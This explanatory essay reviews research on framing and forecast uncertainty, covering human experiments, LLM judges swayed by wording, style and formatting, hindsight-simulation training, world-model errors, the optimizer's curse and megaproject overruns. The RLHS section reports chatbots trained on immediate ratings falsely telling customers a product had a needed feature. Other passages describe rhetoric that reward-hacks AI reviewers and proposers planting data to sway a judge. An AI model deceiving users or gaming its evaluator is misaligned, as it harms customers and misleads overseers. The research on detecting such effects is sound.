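In *Does ambiguity aversion influence the framing effect during decision making?*, Osmont and colleagues (2015) had thirty-seven people choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The researchers varied the wording of the choice and whether the gamble's odds were clear or ambiguous. Framing affected choices in both conditions. With clear odds, it reversed people's preference between the sure amount and the gamble. People preferred the sure amount under either wording when the odds were ambiguous, and framing changed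 only how strongly they preferred it.

If, hypothetically, a change of wording lowered support for the safe option from 60% to 40%, the majority would change sides. A drop from 90% to 70% would be just as large, but the safe option would still win. Unknown odds may therefore make framing less likely to decide the outcome when one of the options is safe. This would not apply if every plan had unknown odds, as two forty-year transport schemes do. The experiment also had only 37 participants, so it is weak evidence about how the strength of framing compares in the two conditions.

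More studies have tested whether people's attitude to unknown odds depends on whether they stand to gain or lose. Most found that people avoid unknown odds when they stand to gain, but are neutral towards them or even favour them when they stand to lose. If wording alone could cause that switch, a proposer could make a plan with unknown odds more attractive by describing its results as losses avoided.

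Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, found no such switch. They used the card game again, but in the loss version each player started with 25 plastic coins worth £1 each and could lose up to 20. Players still left with between £5 and £25, so only the description had changed. The loss wording did not make players neutral towards unknown odds or more inclined to choose them. Making it more obvious which bet had unknown odds also had little effect.

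This null result should be taken seriously because the design isolates the effect of wording, whereas in a study with real losses people may respond to the losses themselves. However, the study tested only one type of wording. *On the robustness of higher order attitudes to ambiguity framing* describes experiments that varied how the ambiguity itself was presented, such as two harms or one harm and one favour. In theory people's attitudes should have stayed the same, but they consistently changed.

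Wording can affect people's investment decisions when they aren't given odds. Bosman and Kräussl had people read news about several stocks, written in either a positive or a negative tone. Those who read the positive version predicted higher returns, especially for stocks that had done badly, and were more likely to buy. But the experiment had no comparison group that knew the odds, so we can't tell from it whether the missing odds strengthened the effect of tone.

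The wording of a question can change the answer even when the choice involves no forecast. In a 1993 experiment by Eldar Shafir and colleagues, people read about two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in most respects, while the other had strong advantages, such as a high income, and strong drawbacks, such as frequent travel for work. People tended to pick the second parent both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that striking qualities give people more material for a story for or against a parent. A tram scheme with big benefits and big drawbacks might similarly be picked both when a judge is asked which plan to approve and when asked which to reject.

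The experiments with unknown odds give little reason to expect gain and loss wording to have more effect as forecasts get worse, though they suggest it still has some. The evidence that people rely on stories and explanations is stronger, but much of it comes from people who could have used probabilities and didn't.

### Which facts are easy to judge

Distance in time can change which facts people attend to. Michael Sagristano, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman reported in 2002 that people's preferences depended more on the odds for bets they would play soon, and more on the size of the prize for bets further in the future. The participants knew the odds in both cases. Someone proposing a distant project may therefore gain more by promising a large benefit than by showing that a modest one is likely.

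People also give more weight to whatever they can easily evaluate. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| Average price people would pay | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
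| Saw both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who saw only one dictionary therefore relied on the cover. People who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they gave the cover less weight. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily an attribute can be judged on its own. The effect doesn't depend on missing probabilities or a story, since everyone knew exactly what they were buying.

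According to earlier studies that Binmore and colleagues cite, people dislike an option with unknown odds more when they see it beside one with known odds than when they see it alone. Someone proposing a plan with uncertain results would therefore prefer the judge to consider it on its own.

At five years, showing both transport schemes together should help the judge, as it helped the dictionary buyers. A journey of 31 minutes is hard to judge alone, but it is clearly better than one of 34. At forty years the two columns look alike, so putting them side by side doesn't help. The construction cost and the artist's impression of the new tram stop are still easy to judge.

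## Language models as judges: same probabilities, different advice

Developers use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to grade other models' answers, and some reviewers use them to assess scientific papers. A city comparing thousands of possible plans would probably need a language model to judge them, because nobody could read that many outcome sheets. The experiments on people gave little reason to think that describing outcomes as gains or losses matters more when the odds are unknown. Language models give different advice depending on the wording, even when the odds are known exactly.

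### One chance in three wordings

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models released between 2024 and 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious decision, with 60 each on healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome.

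In one scenario, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The neutral wording gives an estimated 60% probability of a positive outcome. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each model saw one wording at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It also rated, from 1 to 5, the risk of the action, how strongly its answer supported a definite course of action, and its own confidence.

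The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Only 0.6% were reversals between yes and no. The recommendation went from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from yes to uncertain in 681. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was nearly always less favourable to the action under the loss wording.

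| Score (1 to 5) | Average change from gain to loss wording |
|---|---|
| Risk of the action | +0.29 |
| Support for a definite course of action | +0.23 |
| Model's stated confidence | +0.35 |

Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording the model had been given. They also found the answers to the loss wording more negative about risk and more directive, by about 0.3 points each, but not reliably more certain in tone.

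Qwen3-VL changed its recommendation least often, in 22% of comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini most often, in 63%. GPT-5, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, still changed its recommendation in 33%.

### The $8,000 investment

Suppose the investor would lose the whole $8,000 if the startup failed. The investment breaks even on average if success brings a profit of about $5,333, because 0.6 × 5,333 is about 0.4 × 8,000. An investor who cares only about averages should invest if the profit would be any larger, and one who cannot afford to lose 40% of their savings should demand more. Neither decision depends on the wording. The scenario doesn't give the possible profit or loss, so "uncertain" is a reasonable answer, but equally so under all three wordings.

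Zhang and colleagues report averages, not the models' answers for this investor. If the models followed the most common pattern, they would answer "uncertain" to a 60% chance of success and "no" to a 40% chance of failure. An investor who hears "uncertain" may ask to see the startup's accounts, while one who hears "no" will probably keep the money in the bank.

A model judging plans is supposed to score the outcomes, whatever the person describing them hopes or fears. Its sensitivity to wording would be easier to defend if it were giving advice, because someone who mentions only the chance of failure may have doubts, and a good adviser might pick up on them.

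Wording mattered most for actions that would probably fail. The loss wording raised the risk score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when the chance was 80%. Someone proposing an action that is unlikely to succeed therefore has the most to gain from controlling how the outcome sheet states the odds.

Some of these changes could be random, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three models three times. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 7.1% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it in about 34%.

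They also tried two remedies. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the changes to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt (60% that it will lead to a good outcome, 40% that it will not) reduced them to 6.7%, about the same as random variation. The second remedy makes the advice consistent but not necessarily good, and it requires a probability, which a forty-year forecast may not provide.

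### Same facts, different emphasis

An outcome sheet can also favour a plan through what it emphasises. For *Framing Matters* (2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues collected about 24,000 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between obligations to work, family and friends. A language model then rewrote the choices in ways meant to leave the facts unchanged.

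Some rewrites emphasised particular values, changing a post with "harmful ideology" to "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Others stressed the immediate consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other, or described one option more vividly. All favoured the option the model had originally rejected. For comparison, the researchers used plain paraphrases that favoured neither option. The table shows how often each of three small models changed its decision, with the figure for plain paraphrases in brackets.

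| Emphasis | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The models often changed their judgments after a paraphrase alone, so the raw figures exaggerate the effect of framing. Beyond the effect of paraphrasing, emphasis on values added 15 to 26 percentage points, emphasis on time added 7 to 18, and vividness added nothing. Some of the rewrites arguably changed the facts as well. For example, calling an idea "contested" is a different claim from calling it harmful, and a judge should care whether a consequence arrives this week or months from now.

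Hwang and colleagues also examined the models with the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state partway through processing into the words it would produce at that point. The cases where the decision changed differed sharply from the others only in the middle to late stages of processing. After the rewrites about time, words such as "immediate" and "instantly" became prominent in Mistral, which suggests that the wording had made one option seem urgent. The rewrites about values had the largest effect on decisions, but the logit lens showed no readable pattern for them.

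Their remedy, VALIGN, involves no further training. It begins with an instruction to look past urgency and vividness and decide by core values. While the model reads the prompt, VALIGN also adjusts its internal state, a long list of numbers written here as h:

u = h + αw

h′ = u − Σ (u · vᵢ) vᵢ

The first line shifts the state towards w, a direction extracted from the model's own account of its values, and α sets the strength of the shift. The second removes the state's components along v₁ to v₄, the four directions that respond most to wording about time and vividness. Overall, the share of decisions that changed fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral.

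VALIGN helped Llama a lot and Mistral only a little. It requires access to a model's internal state, which a city using a model through a web service would not have. It also makes decisions steadier by relying on the model's own values, which may not be the ones the city wants applied. Simply instructing the models to be objective raised the share of changed decisions above 50% in all three. Choosing at random between two options would change about half the decisions, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing.

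### Assumptions in the question

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) kept the evidence the same and varied the question. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. A neutral question asks which of four legal categories the problem belongs to. Other versions ask whether it is a "courts" problem, which is correct, or a "consumer" problem, which is not.

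One study tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 55% to 62% with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the right option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, did slightly better when the question named a wrong option than when the wording was neutral. Larger models were generally less affected by misleading questions than smaller ones from the same family.

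The models were less accurate when the question itself named a wrong option (28% to 61% across the models) than when a neutral question came with a reason that favoured a wrong option (67% to 85%). Accuracy with such a reason was higher than with no reason at all, probably because the reasons also pointed the models to useful facts. Asking a model "Is the tram the better plan?" could therefore bias its judgement more than giving it a paragraph in favour of the tram and then asking "Which plan is better?"

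Kim and colleagues emphasise that no model answered every version of any yes-or-no case correctly. This test is very demanding because each case had about 63 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 4% of cases. The effect of wording on actions was also modest. A simulated household robot completed 58% of its task when the question named the right option and 53% when it named a wrong one.

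### Confident prose

Scientific authors are also proposers, since they describe their own work and gain if a reviewer approves it. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed them. The confident versions consistently received better reviews, and the effect was strong. Whether the English resembled a native speaker's had much less effect.

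The cautious rewrites differed from the originals more than the confident ones did. They had about 14 hedges, such as "appears", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident rewrites. The models may therefore have been penalizing heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. That could be a serious problem for long-range plans, because an honest description of 2066 needs more hedges than a dishonest one.

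In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI reviewers on 120 papers, changing one feature of a paper at a time. Drawing more attention to the comparisons and patterns in the results raised the overall score by about 0.3 points on average, and playing down the method's advantages lowered it by about the same amount. Changing this emphasis shifted the chance of at least a weak recommendation to accept by 13 percentage points on average. Making claims of novelty bolder or more cautious also had a clear effect, while fancier vocabulary had almost none.

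The size of the effect depended heavily on the reviewer, and some changes meant to help a paper lowered its score. Asking reviewers to be strict lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but did not make them consistently less sensitive to style. After rewriting, papers with low initial scores tended to rise and those with high scores to fall, as expected if the first score was partly luck. Comparing favourable and unfavourable rewrites of the same paper therefore gives better evidence of the effect than comparing a rewrite with the original.

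*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language can even raise the score a model gives a mathematical solution for correctness, and warnings in the prompt only partly prevent this. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found that models decided complaints differently when the same facts were written in different styles. It estimated that irrelevant features of the writing had roughly four to seven times as much influence as relevant content. That ratio may be too high, because the versions of each complaint were meant to have the same content, so content could explain little of the difference in decisions.

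Layout can matter as much as style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human judges. Using the same format for all outcome sheets would remove this advantage.

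The judge's explanations are unlikely to reveal such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to answers and found that models favoured those labelled as recent or written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

Some persuasion is legitimate, though. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models argued legal cases before other models acting as judges. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the advocates were less persuasive when the researchers gave them the arguments from the original case. This suggests that some of their success came from finding new arguments rather than from eloquence. The evidence is weak, because the effect was small and a fair coin would land heads at least 14 times in 20 about 6% of the time. But if this interpretation is right, a judge who never sees a proposer's case will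 miss some good arguments.

### Questions without a base rate

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) asked seven models 31 questions chosen because they seemed to have no defensible base rate. Twenty were long-range forecasts, such as which two powers would be the first to sign a binding treaty on AI safety by the end of 2032. The others involved invented terms or strategic choices with crucial information missing. The models could choose "cannot be determined", which Bogdan counted as correct.

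The models chose it 77% of the time when they answered directly, 67% when told to reason in three steps or fewer, and 62% when told to reason with no limit. Accuracy on arithmetic and on questions with known odds hardly changed. After adjusting for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated that reasoning lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 26.

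The effect was strong in three Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o showed inconclusive signs of it. The smallest model, Phi-3.5, chose "cannot be determined" more often when it reasoned. In a stricter analysis that let the effect of reasoning vary by question, the overall result narrowly missed Bogdan's threshold for confidence. None of the seven models was specially trained to reason at length.

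Whether "cannot be determined" is the right answer is also debatable. The AI forecasters that Scott Alexander consulted gave a treaty between the United States and China a 1% or 2% chance. A forecaster with similar doubts about all the other pairs of powers would sensibly answer Bogdan's question with "no such treaty", and Bogdan would mark that wrong. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from models guessing reasonably.

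Some of the questions that Bogdan discarded are more revealing. One asked which type of asset would be the first to lose more than half its value by the end of 2030, and 94% of the answers were commercial property. Another asked about a race between medical technologies, and 82% of the answers were mRNA treatments for cancer. Bogdan attributes this agreement to models choosing the candidate that the press and other sources discuss most. If so, a plan that fits a popular story starts with an advantage. However, people may discuss a candidate a lot because it is the most likely one.

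Bogdan removed such questions because the models gave the same definite answer. The 77% therefore comes from a selected set of questions and probably overstates how often models respond that the answer cannot be known.

### Vague forecasts and framing together

None of these studies varies both a forecast's framing and its precision or horizon. Zhang and colleagues always gave an exact probability. Hwang and colleagues changed how soon the consequences seemed to arrive, but not how well anyone could predict them. Bogdan asked long-range questions but did not compare gain and loss wordings. The central hypothesis, that judges rely more on descriptions as forecasts get worse, is therefore untested for language models.

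Researchers could test this hypothesis with the startup scenario by replacing the 60% with a range of 40% to 80%, or with no estimate, and setting the outcome either next year or in 2066. If the hypothesis is right, the answers to the gain and loss versions should differ more as the forecast becomes vaguer or more distant.

The difference could also shrink, because a model given a wide range may answer "uncertain" under both wordings. That would look like resistance to framing but would not help anyone choose. The wording might also have less effect with a range such as 30% to 70%, which describes the chance of failure as well as the chance of success. Making the model choose between two equally uncertain plans would rule out "uncertain" as an answer, and would be closer to the city's choice between the tram and the bus lanes.

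## Training an AI on simulated outcomes

A judge that can be swayed by wording does more harm when its ratings also train the AI that proposes the plans. Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is a rating from a person or from a language model used in place of a person. If raters give cheerful predictions higher ratings, the chatbot learns to make them whether or not they come true.

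Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until the rater has seen what the advice led to. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In the main experiments, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products, and each example used for training went through four steps:

1. The chatbot answered the customer's questions. It could see a table of the products' features, which the customer could not.
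2. A simulated customer, played by a larger language model, bought one of the products or left the shop.
3. A world model revealed the outcome, such as whether the new television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. The evaluator, again the larger language model, compared the service with another shop's and said which was better.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims shape that guess.

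### Foresight value and hindsight value

The *foresight value* of a conversation is the benefit the customer expects from it, given what they now believe. The *hindsight value* is the benefit the world model expects from what the customer goes on to do. If s stands for the facts about the products, z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation and U for the benefit, then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs given z

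hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

The benefit depends on z in both lines, because the conversation affects what the customer buys. The conversation also affects how good the purchase is expected to be, but only in the first line.

In one of the test conversations, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its table listed the resolution as "not specified". Suppose that 30% of such televisions have 8K resolution, and that a purchase is worth 1 if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who is 95% sure of the chatbot's claim expects a benefit of 0.90. A world model that uses only the 30% rate predicts −0.40. The false claim raises the foresight value but doesn't change the hindsight value.

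This works only if the world model has no access to the conversation, so Liang and colleagues leave it out of the model's prompt. If it were included, the model might treat the chatbot's claim as fact and predict a delighted customer, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. They argue that without the conversation, inaccurate predictions don't encourage dishonesty, because nothing the chatbot says will change the errors.

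### Shopping with a simulated customer

Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so 1 was the best possible result. The table shows the results for one small chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

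| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after the outcome, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after the outcome, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed. They would have been better off leaving the shop without buying anything, but they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Replacing the larger world model with the chatbot's own, less accurate one lowered the score by only 0.06, which supports the argument that independence matters more than accuracy here.

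### The study with 200 people

The 200 participants in a later study each spent about five minutes on one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

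| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot over another. The outcomes in this study came from the real feature table, so the benefit of training on simulated outcomes carried over to true ones. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

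But the outcome was a single purchase, and one fact determined whether it was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture a process with many stages and a long chain of causes.

### What the evaluator remembers and never learns

Liang and colleagues predict the outcome without using the chatbot's words, but the evaluator bases the rating on both the predicted outcome and the earlier conversation. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they could base their second rating only on the conversation.

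Remembering the conversation does little harm to a rater's judgment when the outcome is clear, because a pleasant chat cannot make up for a television with the wrong resolution. If the outcome is a vague range for 2066, the remembered advice may determine the rating, as descriptions did for the two-cue judge discussed earlier. Giving the rating to someone who never saw the conversation would prevent this.

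A chatbot can also benefit from what the simulation leaves out. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and overpaid by $180, for a true utility of 0.81. In the main version of the method, the simulation reveals nothing about products the customer didn't buy, so the evaluator had no reason to mark the chatbot down. An outcome sheet has the same weakness if the proposer decides which alternatives appear on it.

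### Longer simulations

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings get closer to ideal ones as the evaluator sees more of the future. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a share γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value lies beyond N steps. If γ is 0.97 a year, a five-year simulation leaves 83% of the possible difference unseen, and a forty-year simulation leaves 29%. The proof accounts for the missing years but not for mistakes in the simulated years, which become more likely as the simulation gets longer.

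A text world model, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, takes a situation and a possible action and returns a written account of what follows, such as a new web page or a user's reply. To look further ahead, it usually takes its own last prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step has an independent chance ε of going wrong, the chance that the simulation has left the true path after t steps is

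1 − (1 − ε)^t

If a simulator has a 5% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 14% after three steps and 64% after twenty. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared a language model with programs written to simulate the same three small worlds. None of the language model's 24 twenty-step simulations matched the true sequence exactly, while all 24 of the programs' did. A correct program stays correct over any number of steps, but nobody has a program that correctly simulates a city.

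An exact match is a strict test, since some errors have little effect later. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 and multiplies earlier errors by L. After ten steps the total is 26 if L is 1.2, but only 4.5 if L is 0.8, where it never exceeds 5 however many steps follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a bound of this kind and warns that long simulations can amplify small errors very quickly when the system does not damp them.

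In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how forecast accuracy declined over longer horizons in a business simulation. GPT-5.2's predictions of a company's cash, subscribers and unresolved problems scored 93 out of 100 at one step and 69 at ten. A naive forecast that repeated the company's latest figures scored 90 and 59. So although GPT-5.2 became less accurate, its lead over the naive forecast grew from 3 points to 10.

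Wang and colleagues also planted a false fact in the starting data, a loss of $5,000 a week. A model that worked step by step dropped 8 to 14 points at every horizon. Their own model, which lists all the changes in a single pass, dropped 3 points at one step and almost none at ten. A proposer who supplies the starting data could plant such an error without addressing the judge. If the tram team provides the current passenger counts, the world model is not fully independent of the team.

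Errors do not always build up badly. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents work out their actions inside a trained text simulator, then replayed those actions in the real environment. In three text games with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. On a shopping website, where searches can return many kinds of products, the figure was 67%. A city's development over forty years is much more like the website than the games, and far less predictable than either.

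### Predictions that ignore the plan

A forecast can be accurate but useless for choosing between plans. To test text world models for this fault, Wang and colleagues compared three strategies, including rapid growth and cost cutting, for companies with a shared history. They then checked whether each prediction was closer to the result of its own strategy than to the results of the others. Two standard language-model designs did slightly worse on this test than a forecaster that was not given the strategy. The new model did only slightly better than that forecaster, and earlier versions of it had shown no reliable advantage.

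*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) reports a similar problem in robotics. It compares a model trained on expert demonstrations with one trained on demonstrations with random variations in the movements. The two predicted ordinary behaviour about equally well, but the second was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action in one task and 48% better in the other. The comparison covers only two simulated tasks. Still, the result makes sense because a model trained only on good decisions has little evidence about the alternatives, and the same is true of a model trained on records of what cities actually built.

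### Agents with a perfect view of the future

Better predictions help only if the judge can use them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and a box-pushing puzzle. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks. Requiring models to use it made the results worse. Many got stuck planning repeatedly without acting.

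These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. But *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar problem in agents that operate a computer. An earlier system, R-WoM (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), had raised success rates by combining simulated next steps with software tutorials. Simulation helped up to about three steps ahead with tutorials and two without. The 2026 study separated the effects of simulation and tutorials. With a tutorial but no simulation, one agent completed 57.4% of its tasks. When its judge could also see the true screens three steps ahead, it completed 58.0%, a difference well within chance. The judge often failed to recognise from those screens that a task was finished or making progress.

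Simulation helped agents that had no tutorial, so foresight is more useful when there are no written instructions, as should be the case with a new tram line. But if a judge can misread an accurate screenshot from three clicks ahead, an accurate forecast for 2066 would not guarantee a good decision.

Success after training on predictions is weak evidence that the predictions were right. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict what they would see next in a text game of household tasks. Success on a single attempt rose from 11% to 37%. When the researchers trained agents on observations from the wrong moments, prediction accuracy was less than half as high, but success still reached 35%. Extra training cannot by itself explain the hindsight result, because Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots. Giving the evaluator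 similarly mismatched outcomes, taken from other people's purchases, would show how much the content of the simulated outcomes matters.

### The best-looking of 100 plans

A world model can favour the wrong plans even if it does not take the proposer's words as input. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the forecast for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. If the judge picks the plan with the highest forecast, that plan will be overrated by about 2.5s on average, because it is the one with the largest error. The average is about 1.5s with 10 plans and 3.2s with 1,000. This happens even if nobody writes anything persuasive or knows which forecasts are wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits James Smith and Robert Winkler with naming this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

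The effect grows with the horizon because the prediction error, s, grows. If the error in predicted journey times is 1 minute at five years and 8 minutes at forty, the best-looking of 100 equal plans will seem 2.5 minutes faster than it is at five years and 20 minutes faster at forty. Only errors specific to a plan contribute, since errors common to all plans cancel out.

A proposer can select among plans before the judge sees any of them. The tram team could run 100 versions of its route through the world model and submit the one with the best forecast. The judge would see only that plan and its unaltered forecast. Reinforcement learning does much the same over many rounds, since it rewards whatever the world model rates highly. If the simulated shop wrongly predicted that refurbished televisions never break, a chatbot trained with hindsight simulation would learn to recommend them, and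 it could do so while describing them honestly. The independence that removes the incentive to lie would not prevent this.

Accuracy on past cases is not a sufficient safeguard. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the option it leads to has none of the predicted benefit. The search picks an extreme option that is rare in the data, where the model's errors are largest. A search through unusual transport plans would tend to do the same, because nobody has tried them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists partial remedies for errors in long simulations, such as comparing several models and keeping simulations short, but notes that none eliminates the problem.

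### Shrinking the forecasts

Real plans differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let t be the standard deviation of the plans' true values. The share of the spread in forecasts that reflects real differences is

h² = t² / (t² + s²)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the best-looking plan's true lead over the average plan is, on average, h² times its predicted lead, and the rest of the predicted lead is error. The table applies this to 100 plans with t = 1 and the two-cue judge's noise levels, 0.5 at short range and 5 at long range.

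| | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| h² | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Predicted lead of the best-looking plan | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| True lead | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Overrating | 0.6 | 12.3 |

The plan that looks most impressive on paper is the long-range one, and almost all of its lead is error.

The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards a base rate, which here is the average value of such plans, by multiplying the forecast's distance from that average by h². This reduces the forecast of 12.8 to 0.5, which is right on average. If the values of h² and the base rate are correct, this works even when the judge doesn't know how many drafts the proposer discarded. But those values have to come from the record of past forecasts, and hardly any record exists for forty-year forecasts.

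Shrinkage can also change which plan wins. Suppose an untested plan has a predicted lead of 8 and an error of 5, while a familiar one has a predicted lead of 1 and an error of 0.5. Shrinkage reduces the untested plan's lead to 0.3 and the familiar plan's to 0.8. A proposer therefore gains less by choosing plans that the world model predicts least accurately.

However, if all the plans are equally uncertain, shrinkage narrows the gaps between their estimates without changing their order. In the table's example, the average gap between the top two plans after shrinkage is 0.32 at short range and 0.07 at long range. With these gaps, the leading plan is actually better about 70% of the time at short range and 52% at long range.

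Shrinkage stops the judge from trusting a lead that is mostly error, but the proposers' wording can still easily break a near tie, as it could with the two-cue judge. To overtake the first plan, the second plan's description would have to leave an impression 6.4 points better at short range, but only 0.3 points better at long range.

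## Railways, roads and dams: proposers and forecasts that are checked too late

Large public projects are the best-documented case of proposers whose forecasts are tested only after approval. A government that approves a railway may wait 15 years for the first passenger, long after the promoters got the decision they wanted, whereas a customer in a simulated shop learns within seconds whether a television has the right resolution. Often the promoters or their own analysts produced the forecasts, so these projects show what can happen without an independent world model.

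### Costs and passengers

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. It used the estimate decision makers had when they approved each project, and adjusted for inflation. Of these projects, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

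In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the same three researchers compared traffic forecasts with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester gathered data on the costs or benefits of 2,062 projects, including dams, power plants and buildings, in 104 countries.

| Average result compared with forecast | Rail | Roads |
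|---|---|---|
| Cost, 2002 study | 45% higher | 20% higher |
| Cost, 2021 study | 40% higher | 24% higher |
| First-year traffic, 2005 study | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |

The rail traffic figure leaves out two German lines that did unusually well; including them reduces the shortfall to 40%. Half of the road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low. Dams had the highest average cost overrun in the 2021 study, at 85%.

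Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls compound each other. In the 2021 data, the average railway cost 1.40 times its estimate and brought 0.66 times the expected benefit. At those averages, a line forecast to bring benefits of 2 for every 1 spent would return 2 × 0.66 / 1.40, or about 0.94, which is less than it cost. This estimate is rough because only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both costs and benefits. Some projects turn out better than forecast. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than forecast, but its benefits were 90% higher.

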